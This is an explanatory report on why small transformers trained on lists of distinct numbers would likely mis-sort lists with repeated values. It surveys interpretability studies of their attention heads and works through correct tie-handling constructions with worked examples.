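# Repeated values as a test of how transformers sort lists

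## What does a repeated value test in a network that sorts?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Researchers who want to know what procedure a transformer has learned often train a very small one on a problem with well-known solutions, then examine how it works internally. Sorting a list of numbers is a common choice. Several of these studies use only lists in which every number is different. A network can sort all such lists correctly with a procedure that fails when a number occurs twice. Testing it on a list with a repeat is therefore an easy way to learn something about the network that its score on lists without repeats doesn't show.

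### The task

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a small network on sequences like this one:

8, 3, 5, separator, 3, 5, 8

The format comes from McDougall, who set a network of this kind as a puzzle for other researchers in 2023. The unsorted numbers come first, followed by a *separator*, a special symbol that marks the end of the unsorted list and the start of the sorted output. From there on, the network has to predict each number from everything before it. If the sorted list begins 3, 5, 8, the network should predict 3 at the separator, 5 at the 3, and 8 at the 5. The loss (the measure of error that training reduces) leaves out its predictions at earlier positions.

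During training, the network always receives the correct sorted numbers up to the current point. When it sorts a list on its own, it adds each number it writes to the end of the sequence and predicts the next number from the longer sequence.

The standard lists in this study hold ten numbers between 0 and 50, with no repeats. Ten independent draws from those 51 numbers would include a repeat about 61 percent of the time. A *tie* is two or more entries in a list with the same value, and a value's *multiplicity* is the number of times it occurs. In lists without ties, every value has multiplicity 0 or 1.

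### How a transformer reads the list

The network receives each number as a token from a fixed vocabulary of 52 tokens, one for each of the 51 numbers and one for the separator. Each token has an embedding, a vector learned during training. Nothing in the vocabulary marks 8 as larger than 5, so the network has to learn the order of the numbers from examples. Tied entries in a list are the same token, so they start from the same vector.

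A network can tell copies of a repeated value apart by their positions in the list. In the simplest scheme described in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the network has an embedding for each position and adds it to the embedding of the token there. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) left position embeddings out of the sorting networks in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* because they wanted networks that could also sort lists longer than those in training.

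Attention is the step that moves information between positions. The part of the network that does this is an attention head, and a layer may have several. From the vector at each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector, each by multiplying with a matrix of learned weights. (The value vector has nothing to do with the values in the list.) The *attention score* of position i for position j is

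score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

where qᵢ is the query at i, kⱼ the key at j, and d the length of these two vectors. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The head adds up the value vectors in proportion to these weights, multiplies the sum by one more matrix, and adds the result to the vector at position i.

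In the sequence 8, 3, 5, separator, 3, the next number should be 5. Suppose the final 3 has a score of 4 for the 5, 2 for the 8, and 0 for each of the other three positions, including its own. Softmax gives the 5 a weight of 84 percent, the 8 a weight of 11 percent, and the others about 1.5 percent each. The head's output therefore comes mostly from the 5, with some of the 8 mixed in.

Training processes a whole sequence at once, including the correct answers, so a position could attend one step to the right and copy the answer. The causal mask prevents this by setting every score for a later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero.

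At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and the network outputs the token with the highest probability. Between attention layers, most transformers also have feedforward layers, which process each position separately. The network that Urdshals and Urdshals studied has no feedforward layers and only one attention layer, which has two heads in the standard version.

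*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attention head's work splits into two parts that researchers can study separately. The *QK circuit* determines how strongly the head attends from one token to another. In a sorting network, a useful QK circuit gives 3 a high attention score for 5 and a lower one for 8. The *OV circuit* determines how attending to a token changes every output logit. In a sorting network it mostly copies, so attending to a 5 raises the logit of 5.

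### What a correct sort has to do

*Insertion Sort With Multisets*, a chapter of a Software Foundations textbook on computer-checked proofs, defines sorting by two conditions. The output must be in order, which here means that it never decreases, and it must be the same *multiset* as the input. A multiset is a collection in which order does not matter but the number of times each value occurs does. The chapter represents a multiset as a function from each value to that number. In its example, a correct program turns [3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5] into [1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 9]. For both lists, the function gives 2 for the value 1, 2 for the value 3 and 3 for the value 5.

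Neither condition implies the other. A program that returns its input unchanged preserves the multiset but usually fails on order. If a program turns [4, 1, 1] into [1, 4, 4], the output is in order, but the program has replaced a 1 with a second 4. Even in formal verification, people sometimes prove only one of the two conditions. *Selection Sort* (el Hakim, 2021) presents a sorting program written for OpenJML, a tool that checks Java code against a specification, and proves that the result is in order but not that it is a rearrangement of the input.

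The multiset condition is much easier to meet when a list has no ties. Suppose a network receives n different numbers and writes n numbers, each taken from the input and each strictly larger than the one before. It has then written n different members of a set of n, so it has written each one exactly once without needing to count. This argument fails when the list has a tie, because a correct output is no longer strictly increasing, and the network has to get the number of copies right as well as the order.

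### Two rules that agree until the first tie

Selection sort is one of the simplest textbook methods, and it too builds its output from the smallest number upwards:

1. Start with an empty output; every entry of the list is waiting.
2. Find the smallest entry that is still waiting.
3. Move that one entry to the end of the output.
4. Go back to line 2 until no entry is waiting.

The short Python program in the University of Toronto's *Selection Sort* works this way. When several copies tie for the smallest value, line 3 moves one and leaves the others for later steps. Which copy it moves doesn't affect the output, since plain numbers with the same value are interchangeable.

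The usual proof that selection sort works uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first round and stays true after each round. For selection sort, the invariant is that after i rounds the output holds the i smallest entries in order, and the rest remain to be moved. York University's lecture slides *More on Correctness* (2019) give nearly the same invariant. It holds at the start because the output is empty. In each round, the entry that moves is at least as large as everything in the output, because the output already holds the smallest entries, so the output stays in order. The move neither creates nor destroys an entry. After the last round, the output therefore meets both conditions for a correct sort: it is in order, and it contains exactly the original entries.

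Course notes from the University of British Columbia (UBC) give a weaker statement, that the output is in order so far, as an example of an invariant that is not enough. A program that began sorting [4, 1, 3] by writing 3 would satisfy it after one step, but could not then write the 1 without breaking the order.

Now compare selection sort with a rule that needs no record of what is waiting. The *successor rule* is to write the smallest input value that is strictly larger than the value just written. (At the separator there is no such value yet, and the rule is to write the smallest value of all.) On [4, 1, 3] the two rules never differ. On [4, 1, 1] they differ at the second step:

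| List | Value just written | Next larger value | Smallest entry not yet written |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 1, 3] | none | 1 | 1 |
| [4, 1, 3] | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| [4, 1, 3] | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| [4, 1, 1] | none | 1 | 1 |
| [4, 1, 1] | 1 | **4** | **1** |

Selection sort then writes the 4 and finishes with 1, 1, 4. The successor rule has written 1, 4 and has one place left to fill, but there is no larger value to put there.

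The two descriptions agree at every step on any list without ties, whatever its length, and not only on [4, 1, 3]. By the invariant, the value that selection sort has just written is the largest in the output, and every waiting entry is at least as large. If all values are different, every waiting entry is strictly larger, so the waiting entries are exactly the input values larger than the one just written. The smallest of them is therefore the same number under either description. The descriptions differ when there is a tie, because right after selection sort writes the first copy of a repeated value, another copy is still waiting, and it is equal to the value just written, not larger.

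### One training set, several rules

Training on lists of different numbers therefore cannot favour selection sort over the successor rule by rewarding better answers, because both give the same answers on those lists. Qi and Zhong trained a one-layer transformer to sort in a machine-learning bootcamp in early 2023. Their lists without ties held ten different numbers from 0 to 14, which allows only 3,003 sorted outputs. They could test every case, apart from reorderings of the input, and the network passed all of them. But another 1,958,253 sorted lists of ten numbers from the same range contain at least one tie, and a perfect score on the 3,003 is compatible with any behaviour on those.

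A third candidate, the *rank rule*, works out which value belongs at output place k directly, without using the value just written. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles short hand-written programs into transformer weights, and one of its examples sorts a list of different numbers by rank. For each entry, the program counts how many entries are smaller and moves the entry to the place with that number, counting places from zero. For [4, 1, 3] the counts are 2, 0 and 1, and the result is 1, 3, 4. For [4, 1, 1] the counts are 2, 0 and 0, so both copies of 1 belong at place 0, the 4 belongs at place 2, and nothing belongs at place 1.

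A list with repeated values can distinguish between sorting rules that give the same output on every list without repeats, and a network's errors are informative too. On the list [4, 1, 1], a network using the plain successor rule would write 4 right after the first 1. If it writes 1, 1, 4, it has not used that rule on that list. It may still not be using selection sort, because rank rules can also be written to handle ties. If a network was trained only on lists without repeats, a wrong answer here is not a sign of bad training, because its training did not determine an answer for lists with repeats.

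Experiments have shown that one training set can produce more than one solution. Gatmiry and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different numbers, keeping the order of the training data fixed and varying only the random initial weights. All the networks they compared sorted perfectly at the training length. When they switched off the second attention layer, some networks still sorted perfectly, but others dropped to an accuracy of about zero. In one set of 100 networks, with numbers from 1 to 128, 26 percent depended on the second layer.

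The two groups also differed on an unusual kind of input, runs of consecutive integers in scrambled order, which the networks that used the second layer sorted and the others did not. Both groups learned to find the next larger number but differed in how they found it, so this is not the contrast between selection sort and the successor rule. The test nonetheless works like a repeated value, because it uses an input on which two solutions with equal scores should give different outputs.

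Consecutive integers are hard because the *gap*, the difference between neighbouring values in the sorted list, is always 1. A tie is a gap of zero. Random lists of different numbers occasionally contain a gap of 1, so training has at least some influence on how a network handles it, but they never contain a gap of zero.

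## Why does a network trained on distinct values fail on a tie?

A training set without ties contains no example of what to write after the first copy of a repeated value. Researchers who have looked inside networks trained this way have nevertheless found, each time, the successor rule, which never writes a value twice, or a rougher version of it.

### What the attention heads do

The easiest network to describe is the one that scored perfectly on lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 14. Qi and Zhong trained it on about 5,000 batches of 1,024 lists. It has one attention head, no feedforward layers, and about 15,000 weights. They used those weights to compute two tables, one for the QK circuit and one for the OV circuit.

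In the QK table, each row stands for the current number, the one the network has just written, and each column for a number the head could attend to. The table is upper-triangular, with high scores where the column's number is larger than the row's and mostly very low scores elsewhere. Along a row, the scores roughly fall as the numbers get larger. When the current number is 5, the head therefore ignores 0 to 4 and attends most to the smallest of the larger numbers in the list. The OV table has its largest entries on the diagonal, so the head copies the numbers it attends to, and the two circuits together carry out the successor rule.

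This network had position embeddings, so it could have followed a different rule at each output position. Qi and Zhong computed the QK table for different positions and found the same triangular pattern every time. A number's position in the unsorted list made almost no difference. Later output positions shifted the scores towards larger numbers, but not enough to break the pattern.

In the table, the head gives more attention to the current number than to numbers six or more above it, and this irregularity matters for ties. A list of ten different numbers from 0 to 14 leaves out only five, so the next number is never more than six higher, and only nine of the 3,003 sorted lists contain a gap of six. The head therefore got very little training in attending that far up. The list with the highest loss was one of those nine: 0, followed by 6 to 14. The network still sorted it correctly. Qi and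 Zhong think this is most likely because all nine lists had come up in training.

In the same month, Bagiński and Kolly (2023) reported the same behaviour in their own one-layer network in *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*. The network searched the unsorted list for numbers greater than the current one and gave more weight to the closer ones. The pattern was clearest with a single head, and networks with more heads developed more complicated procedures.

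The two-headed network of Urdshals and Urdshals is more complicated because its heads divide the numbers between them, so that each head copies only the numbers in certain ranges. Within those ranges, each head follows the familiar procedure. In one example, the sorted list contains 10, 12 and 15, and the current number is 10. One head's OV circuit copies all three numbers, so the choice depends on attention. The QK circuit gives 12 a higher score than 15, and its entry for 10 attending to 10 is zero, which keeps the network from writing 10 again.

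When neighbouring values in the training lists lay closer together, with an average gap of about 2.2 instead of 4.7, the heads no longer divided up the numbers. One head copied across the whole range, and the other slightly lowered the logits of the numbers it attended to. Switching off this second head did not affect accuracy, so the sorting still came from a head that attends to the next larger number and copies it.

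Gatmiry and colleagues found a less precise version of the successor rule in their single-stage networks, which sort perfectly with the second attention layer switched off. The current number attends most strongly to the next larger number in the unsorted list, but it also attends to several numbers above that. At the training length, an average of about 3.6 positions each receive more than 4 percent of the attention. The network can output the right number even when a different one gets the most attention. Gatmiry and colleagues suspect that attention only narrows the list to a few candidates, and that the feedforward layers and the unembedding determine which one is output.

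### The rule on a list with a tie

On the list [3, 1, 1, 2], the successor rule goes wrong at the second place:

| Output place | Value just written | Successor rule writes | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | no larger value exists | 3 |

The rule never writes the missing copy of 1, because it next picks from values above 2 and then from values above 3. Every later value comes out one place early. For a list of n entries with d different values, the rule writes d numbers and leaves n − d places to fill. Ten independent draws from 0 to 50 contain about 9.2 different values on average, so on such lists the rule would typically run out of numbers about one place early, or not at all.

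A real network has to write something in the last place. Softmax weights always add up to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. Training doesn't teach the network what to write after the largest number, because that number ends every training sequence, and neither Qi and Zhong nor Urdshals and Urdshals counted the prediction made there in the loss. The network might plausibly write a second 3, since there is no larger number to attend to. The output would then be 1, 2, 3, 3, which has the right length and is in order, but is not the same multiset as the input.

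Replacing "strictly larger" with "larger or equal" doesn't fix the rule. On [3, 1, 1, 2], the new rule writes 1 and then keeps writing 1 forever, because the 1s stay in the input and the smallest value that is at least 1 is always 1. It does the same on [3, 1, 2], which has no tie. A network that started with this rule would lose it early in training, because the rule gets every list of two or more different numbers wrong.

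One rule writes every value exactly once, and the other keeps writing the smallest value. To sort correctly, the network needs the current value's remaining count, which is the number of copies in the input minus the number already in the output. When sorting [3, 1, 1, 2], the remaining count for the value 1 is one after the first copy is written and zero after the second. The network can't get this count by comparing the current number with the numbers in the list, because the result is the same both times.

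### Why training works against repeats

Training on distinct values does more than leave ties out. Whenever the current number is 5, the correct next number is something other than 5, and the same is true of every number in every training list. The effect on the network follows from the usual loss for this task, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct token. If p(v) is the probability of token v, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's logit is

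p(v) − 1 for the correct token, and p(v) for every other token

Training raises the logit of the correct token and lowers all the others. When the values in a list are distinct, the current number is never the correct next token, so training always lowers its logit. A list of ten numbers gives nine predictions of this kind, because the current token for the first prediction is the separator. Urdshals and Urdshals used batches of 512 lists, so each training step contained 4,608 predictions that lowered the logit of the current number.

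The network can avoid predicting the current number again in two ways. It can give the current number a low attention score for itself, as in the example with 10, 12 and 15. It can also lower the number's logit without using attention, because the number's own vector stays in the sum that the unembedding converts into logits.

Training uses other parts of the QK circuit far less often. Urdshals and Urdshals divided their network's QK tables into regions and measured how often the training lists used each one. The mean loss was 0.037 in a region used for 28 percent of the predictions and 0.58 in a region used for 0.25 percent. In one region that the training lists never used, larger numbers got more attention than smaller ones, which is the wrong order. A tie is unfamiliar in a different way, because the current number was often a candidate for the next place during training but was never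 the right answer.

Some evidence suggests that networks begin with the opposite tendency. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that transformers early in training tend to output the same token repeatedly. To test whether such outputs are easier to learn, the paper includes an experiment in which a transformer was trained to repeat the first input token to the end of the output. The loss fell without the long plateau seen on the other tasks. If sorting networks start out the same way, training on distinct values has to remove a tendency to repeat that would have produced at least some of the right tokens on a list with ties.

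In early experiments with position embeddings, Gatmiry and colleagues saw each number attending to itself, and the networks needed this to sort accurately even though the lists had no repeats. Attention to the current number therefore does not by itself show that a network is ready to repeat it.

### Why not some other rule?

The pressure against repeats explains why the "larger or equal" rule disappears, but not why these networks don't learn selection sort, which also gives the right answer on every training list. One likely reason is that selection sort is harder for a transformer to carry out.

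Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a way to measure this kind of difficulty. They wrote solutions to tasks in RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. They hypothesize that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training set. Sorting distinct values takes one line, because a single RASP-L operation can apply the successor rule by finding the smallest entry larger than the current one. A program for lists with ties also has to work out how many copies of the current value remain.

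Zhou and colleagues proposed conditions for predicting when a network trained on short inputs will succeed on longer ones. One condition is that the training data must be diverse enough to rule out any shorter program that gives right answers in training but wrong ones elsewhere. If the task is to sort all lists, including those with ties, a training set of distinct values fails this condition because the successor rule is such a program.

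Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in addition. They trained networks to add pairs of random numbers, which seldom require carrying a 1 across many digits. With the answer written in the normal order, the networks failed on longer sums whose carry chains exceeded any in training. When Zhou and colleagues chose the training sums so that carry chains of all lengths were equally common, networks of the same kind learned to handle these longer sums. Such networks could learn the harder procedure, but the original training sums seldom required it.

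The hypothesis is about longer inputs, so applying it to ties requires a further assumption. Zhou and colleagues' sorting networks don't test that assumption, though they sorted lists of 50 numbers well after training on lists with a maximum length of 35 or more. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), which analyses the same task, notes that a list can be no longer than the number of available tokens, which is true only if no token repeats. Program length also can't be the whole explanation, since Gatmiry and colleagues' networks learned different ways to sort from the same training data.

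The form of the output matters as well. Bhalla, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, also used lists without repeats, but their networks sorted by swapping neighbours rather than writing out a sorted list. A network saw the numbers from 1 to 6, or from 1 to 8, in scrambled order and repeatedly chose two neighbours to swap, receiving a reward once the list was in order. The networks that learned the task well roughly encoded the order of all the numbers in their attention weights, rather than searching for the next larger number. About 76 percent of the time, they made the swap where neighbouring weights differed most.

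A tie could still confuse a network like this, which might, for example, swap two equal numbers back and forth. But it could never lose a copy, because swapping only moves entries around. The trace above is missing a 1 because the network there both writes its output from scratch and finds each new value by comparing it with the last one.

### What one attention layer cannot distinguish

The explanation so far has been about training, but some networks also have a limit that no choice of training lists can remove. Gatmiry and colleagues mention it when they explain why they used repeated values for a related task, finding the smallest number in a list, but not for sorting. They state that a single attention layer without position information can't sort lists with duplicates, because the network has to keep track of how many copies to write. They don't give a proof. The argument below is this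 report's own, based on the definition of attention.

Suppose the network has just written a 1, and compare two situations:

| Sequence so far | Copies of 1 | Copies of 2 | Separators | Last token | Correct next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 2, separator, 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2, separator, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the upper row, the list has three 1s and the network has written one of them, so it should write another. In the lower row, the list has two 1s and the network has written both, so it should write 2 next.

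Without position information, every copy of a token enters the attention layer as the same vector, and so has the same key and the same value vector wherever it stands. Let q be the last token, s(q, v) its attention score for token v, u(v) what a head adds to the output when it attends to v, and c(v) the number of times v occurs in the sequence so far. Collecting the identical terms in the softmax gives

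head output = Σ c(v) · exp(s(q, v)) · u(v) / Σ c(v) · exp(s(q, v))

where both sums run over all tokens in the vocabulary. The output depends only on the last token and on the counts. These are the same in both rows of the table, so the head produces exactly the same output in both. The network then gives the same answer twice, and one of the two must be wrong.

Adding heads doesn't change this. Each head has its own scores and copying circuit, but its output depends on the same counts and last token, so its output is the same in both cases. Feedforward layers don't help either, because they process each position separately and receive identical input in both cases.

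The head adds two numbers that the network would need to subtract. If a list contains m copies of the current value and the network has written w of them, the sequence so far contains m + w copies, and m − w remain to be written. In the table, m + w is 4 in both cases (3 + 1 and 2 + 2), but the remaining counts are 2 and 0.

The proof requires a value that occurs at least three times. If no value occurs more than twice, m + w can only be 2 (a single value, already written), 3 (a pair with one copy written) or 4 (a pair with both copies written). Because these totals differ, a network could in principle learn to write another copy when the total is 3 and move on otherwise. One attention layer therefore doesn't make success on [3, 1, 1, 2] impossible, and a network that fails on it must fail for another reason.

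The proof also doesn't cover networks with a second attention layer. After the first layer, the vector at each position can depend on everything before it, so the vectors for a 1 before the separator and a 1 after it no longer have to be the same. The limit therefore applies to the single-stage networks of Gatmiry and colleagues only when their second attention layer is switched off.

### What changes when all lists have the same length

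One sequence in the table comes from a list of four numbers and the other from a list of three. If every list has four, the second situation never occurs. This exception, also worked out here, holds for any fixed length as long as the output so far is correct.

Let n be the length of every list and T the number of tokens in the sequence so far. Leaving out the n input numbers and the separator, the network has written T − n − 1 numbers. The output is in order, so it already contains every copy of each value smaller than q. Such a value occurs equally often in the input and in the output, so half of its count belongs to the output. What is left over must be copies of q:

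w = T − n − 1 − ½ Σ c(v), with the sum over all values v smaller than q

remaining count of q = c(q) − 2w

The sequence 1, 1, 1, 2, separator, 1 has six tokens and no value smaller than 1. With n = 4, w = 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, and the remaining count is 4 − 2 = 2. With n = 3, the same six tokens give w = 2 and a remaining count of 0. The counts are the same in both calculations, so which answer is right depends only on the length of the list.

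The network can recover how many times a number occurs, even though attention weights are shares of a total. The separator occurs exactly once in every sequence, so comparing the attention on a number with the attention on the separator gives the count. If the list length is fixed, there are finitely many possible sequences, and a wide enough feedforward layer after the attention could map each combination of counts and last token to the right answer. The statement by Gatmiry and colleagues is therefore too broad if read literally, but it is correct for a network that has to sort lists of varying length, which is what they wanted their networks to do.

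The distinction matters for the networks whose attention heads are described above, because each was trained on lists of only one length. Qi and Zhong used ten numbers per list, as did Urdshals and Urdshals, and Gatmiry and colleagues trained most of their networks only on lists of 16. Qi and Zhong's network also had position embeddings, which directly encode how many numbers it has written. The proof therefore doesn't explain why these networks would fail on a tie at their training length. The better explanation is that the training lists never required the networks to use the information they had.

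### A prediction without a published test

No published experiment appears to have tested a network trained only on distinct values on lists with ties. Qi and Zhong point out that the successor rule doesn't work with duplicates, since the next number could be the current one, but they didn't test this on such a network. The other networks they trained on lists with repeats had already seen ties in training. Gatmiry and colleagues tested duplicates only on networks that find the smallest number. McDougall's puzzle, *Mech Interp Challenge October Deciphering the Sorted List*, asked for adversarial examples (inputs that make the network fail), and a list with a tie is an obvious candidate.

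The trace of [3, 1, 1, 2] is therefore a prediction of what such a network would write, and a fairly safe one when the next larger value is close by. In a list without ties, the sequence contains two copies of the current number, one in the input and one in the output. With a pair, it contains three after the network has written the first copy. By the formula for the head's output, the third copy makes the attention on the current number 1.5 times as large relative to the attention on the next number. If the next number would get 30 times as much attention without the tie, it still gets 20 times as much with it, so the network should skip the second copy.

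The prediction is much less safe when the next value is far away. Suppose the list given to Qi and Zhong's network is nine 0s and a 14. When the current number is 0, the head gives more attention to a single 0 than to the 14, and after the first step the sequence contains ten 0s. The network could well keep writing 0, which would make the first nine places correct without any counting. The error would appear only at the tenth place, where it should write 14. A pair of 1s in a list that also contains a 2 or a 3 is a better test, because gaps of one or two were common in this network's training. If the network wrote both 1s and then the next larger value, it would not be following the plain successor rule.

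## How could a transformer sort repeated values correctly?

To sort [2, 2, 5], a network has to write another 2 after the first 2, and a 5 after the second. The current number is 2 both times, so the network needs other information to distinguish the two steps. It could compare the 2s it has written with the 2s in the list, or check how many output places are left. It could also work out what belongs at each place without using the current number. Researchers have described methods of all these kinds in enough detail to try them on this list. They count output places from zero, so the correct output is 2 at places 0 and 1 and 5 at place 2.

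### Comparing the written copies with the input copies

In *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, Awasthi and Gupta (2023) set out to prove that a transformer without position embeddings can sort lists with repeated values using two layers, each with two attention heads. They designed this transformer to match what they had seen inside trained networks. Their Theorem 5.1 holds for a vocabulary of any size q. The transformer's vectors need a length at most proportional to q, and the longest list it can sort grows exponentially with the number of bits used to store each weight.

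If a value appears m times in the list and w times in the output so far, m − w copies remain to be written, but attention adds the two counts. Awasthi and Gupta get the subtraction by marking the copies before the separator and the copies after it in opposite ways.

The first layer marks whether each number is in the unsorted list or the output. In one of its heads, each number has an attention score of 1 for copies of itself, 3 for the separator and 0 for everything else. A number in the output therefore attends almost entirely to the separator. The causal mask hides the separator from numbers in the unsorted list, which come before it, so they attend to copies of themselves. The feedforward layer turns this difference into a mark of +1 on every copy in the unsorted list and −1 on every copy in the output. The method needs no other position information. At the separator, the layer's second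 head picks out the smallest number in the list, which the network writes first.

In the second layer, one head attends from the current number to all copies of that number and combines their marks. While copies remain, the result is positive and raises the logit of the current number. The other head finds the next larger number in the list and raises its logit by a small fixed amount, ε. The network moves on to the next number once the signal from the marks falls below ε. Awasthi and Gupta point out that the network only has to detect whether the output has fewer copies than the input, so it never needs the actual count.

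This requires very concentrated attention, so the construction multiplies every score by 3 ln n before the softmax, where n is the length of the list. The multiplier grows with the list because many low-scoring tokens can together draw a lot of attention. Gatmiry and colleagues give the exact condition in their analysis of networks that find the smallest number. A token gets more attention than n copies of a competitor combined only if its score is more than ln n higher. For [2, 2, 5], the multiplier is 3 ln 3, or about 3.3, so a score of 1 gives a weight of 27 before normalization and a score of 3 gives a weight of 19,683. When the network has just written the first 2, 99.6 percent of the attention from that 2 goes to the separator.

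### A missing division in the proof

Softmax weights add up to 1, so the head that reads the marks averages them instead of adding them up. If we ignore the small amount of attention that goes to other tokens, the signal for the current number is

(m − w) / (m + w)

One line of the proof includes this division by the total number of copies. The next line leaves it out and treats the signal as m − w. That difference is at least 1 whenever a copy remains, so the proof concludes that any ε up to 1/2 will do. With the division, the signal is weakest when exactly one copy remains. Then w is m − 1, and the signal is

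1 / (2m − 1)

The value of ε has to be smaller than this, which for a pair means smaller than 1/3. The stated limit of 1/2 is already too high for [2, 2, 5]:

| Sequence so far | Signal for 2 | Next number if ε = 0.1 | Next number if ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 5, separator, 2 | 1/3 | 2 | 5 (wrong) |
| 2, 2, 5, separator, 2, 2 | 0 | 5 | not reached |

With ε at 0.5, the network skips the second 2, just as the successor rule does. If a value has more copies, the network writes some of the repeats but stops too early. The signal exceeds 1/2 only while w is less than m/3, so if ten copies are followed by a larger number, the network would write four of them.

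A smaller fixed ε still fails when a value has enough copies. With ε at 0.1, the network handles five copies, where the weakest signal is 1/9, but not six, where it is 1/11. To cover every list up to a maximum length N, ε has to shrink as N grows. A tied value that is followed by a larger one has at most N − 1 copies, so its signal is at least 1/(2N − 3) as long as a copy remains. An ε of 1/(4N) is well below that.

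With this repair, the theorem appears to hold. If the softmax multiplier is also set for length N, the errors from stray attention are of order 1/N², which is much smaller than ε on long lists. A larger multiplier can make them small enough on short lists too. The number of bits needed to store 1/(4N) grows only logarithmically with N, which fits the theorem's exponential relation between bits and list length. The mistake affects the stated bound on ε but not the idea of opposite marks, because dividing by m + w never changes the sign of m − w.

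The construction also distinguishes the two sequences that a single attention layer without position information confuses. The signal for 1 is (3 − 1)/4 = 1/2 after the sequence 1, 1, 1, 2, separator, 1, and (2 − 2)/4 = 0 after the sequence 1, 1, 2, separator, 1, 1.

### Checking how many places are left

A network that knows which output place it is filling doesn't have to mark any copies. Qi and Zhong suggest a rule that extends the successor rule with this information. Let t be the current number, k the place to fill next, n the length of the list, and g the number of entries larger than t. Then the rule is:

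if g ≥ n − k, write the smallest entry larger than t; otherwise, write t again

n − k places are still empty, including place k. The g larger entries must fill g of these places, and further copies of t fill the rest, so n − k − g copies of t remain. If that number is zero, the network should move on to the next value.

On [2, 2, 5], the network writes the smallest number, 2, at place 0 and then continues like this:

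| Place k | Current number t | Larger entries g | Empty places n − k | Number written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Qi and Zhong note that the inequality can't be strict. At place 2, one larger entry remains for one empty place, so a rule that required g to be greater than n − k would write a third 2 there and leave out the 5.

They also express the rule as a formula for the logits. For each number x in the vocabulary, with B standing for a large constant,

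logit of x = B · (number of entries that are at least x) + x, if x is larger than t

logit of x = B · (n − k) + x, if x is not larger than t

Suppose the vocabulary is 0 to 9 and B is 10. At place 1, the logit of 2 is 10 · 2 + 2 = 22 and the logit of 5 is 10 · 1 + 5 = 15, so the network writes 2. At place 2, only one place is empty, so the logit of 2 falls to 12 while the logit of 5 stays at 15. The numbers 3 and 4 aren't in the list, but like 5 they have one entry at least as large. Adding x gives 3, 4 and 5 logits of 13, 14 and 15, so the network writes 5. No entry is as large as 6, so its logit is only 6.

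Qi and Zhong say that attention can do this but don't give the weights. One attention layer followed by a feedforward layer is enough if all lists have the same length. One head can attend equally to the separator and to every entry larger than t. If there are g such entries, the separator gets 1/(1 + g) of the attention, and this share determines g. On [2, 2, 5], the share is 1/2 when t is 2. The numbers already in the output don't affect the count, because none of them is larger than t. A second head can find the next larger entry, and the position embedding gives n − k. The feedforward layer then compares g with n − k to choose between t and the next larger entry.

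On a list without repeated values, no copies of t ever remain, so g always equals n − k. The condition is then true at every step, leaving only the successor rule.

### Finding the value at a place directly

The rank rule doesn't use the current number. Qi and Zhong give a version that handles ties without any special step. For a list with entries a₀ to aₙ₋₁, they define

fₖ(x) = Σ min(0, aᵢ − x) + (k + 0.5) · x

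where the sum runs over all entries. The number x for which fₖ(x) is largest is the one that belongs at place k.

Each term min(0, aᵢ − x) is zero as long as x is no larger than the entry, and becomes more negative as x rises above it. The other part, (k + 0.5) · x, favours large numbers, and does so more strongly at later places. For place 2 of [2, 2, 5], the values at 2, 5 and 6 are

f₂(2) = 0 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 · 2 = 5

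f₂(5) = −3 − 3 + 0 + 2.5 · 5 = 6.5

f₂(6) = −4 − 4 − 1 + 2.5 · 6 = 6

The maximum is at 5, which is correct. The same calculation for every place gives the whole sorted list:

| Place k | fₖ(2) | fₖ(5) | fₖ(6) | Number written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −3.5 | −6 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 6 | 5 |

To see why this works for any list, consider what happens when x increases by 1. Every entry that is no larger than x lowers the sum by 1, and the other part adds k + 0.5. The total change is

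k + 0.5 − (number of entries no larger than x)

The function therefore rises while at most k entries are less than or equal to x, and falls once k + 1 or more are. It peaks at the smallest x with at least k + 1 entries at or below it, which is the entry at position k, counting from zero. The extra 0.5 keeps the change from ever being exactly zero, so two neighbouring numbers never share the maximum.

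A tie makes the slope drop by more than 1 at a single point. In [2, 2, 5], the number of entries no larger than x jumps from 0 to 2 when x reaches 2. The function for place 0 and the function for place 1 both turn downwards at that jump, so both places get a 2. The rule works without assigning each copy to a place or counting the copies already written.

For the middle place of a list with an odd number of entries, the rule amounts to choosing the median, which is the number with the smallest total distance to the entries. In [2, 2, 5], the total distance from 2 is 3, while from 3 it is 4. For the other places, the term (k + 0.5) · x shifts the result towards smaller or larger numbers.

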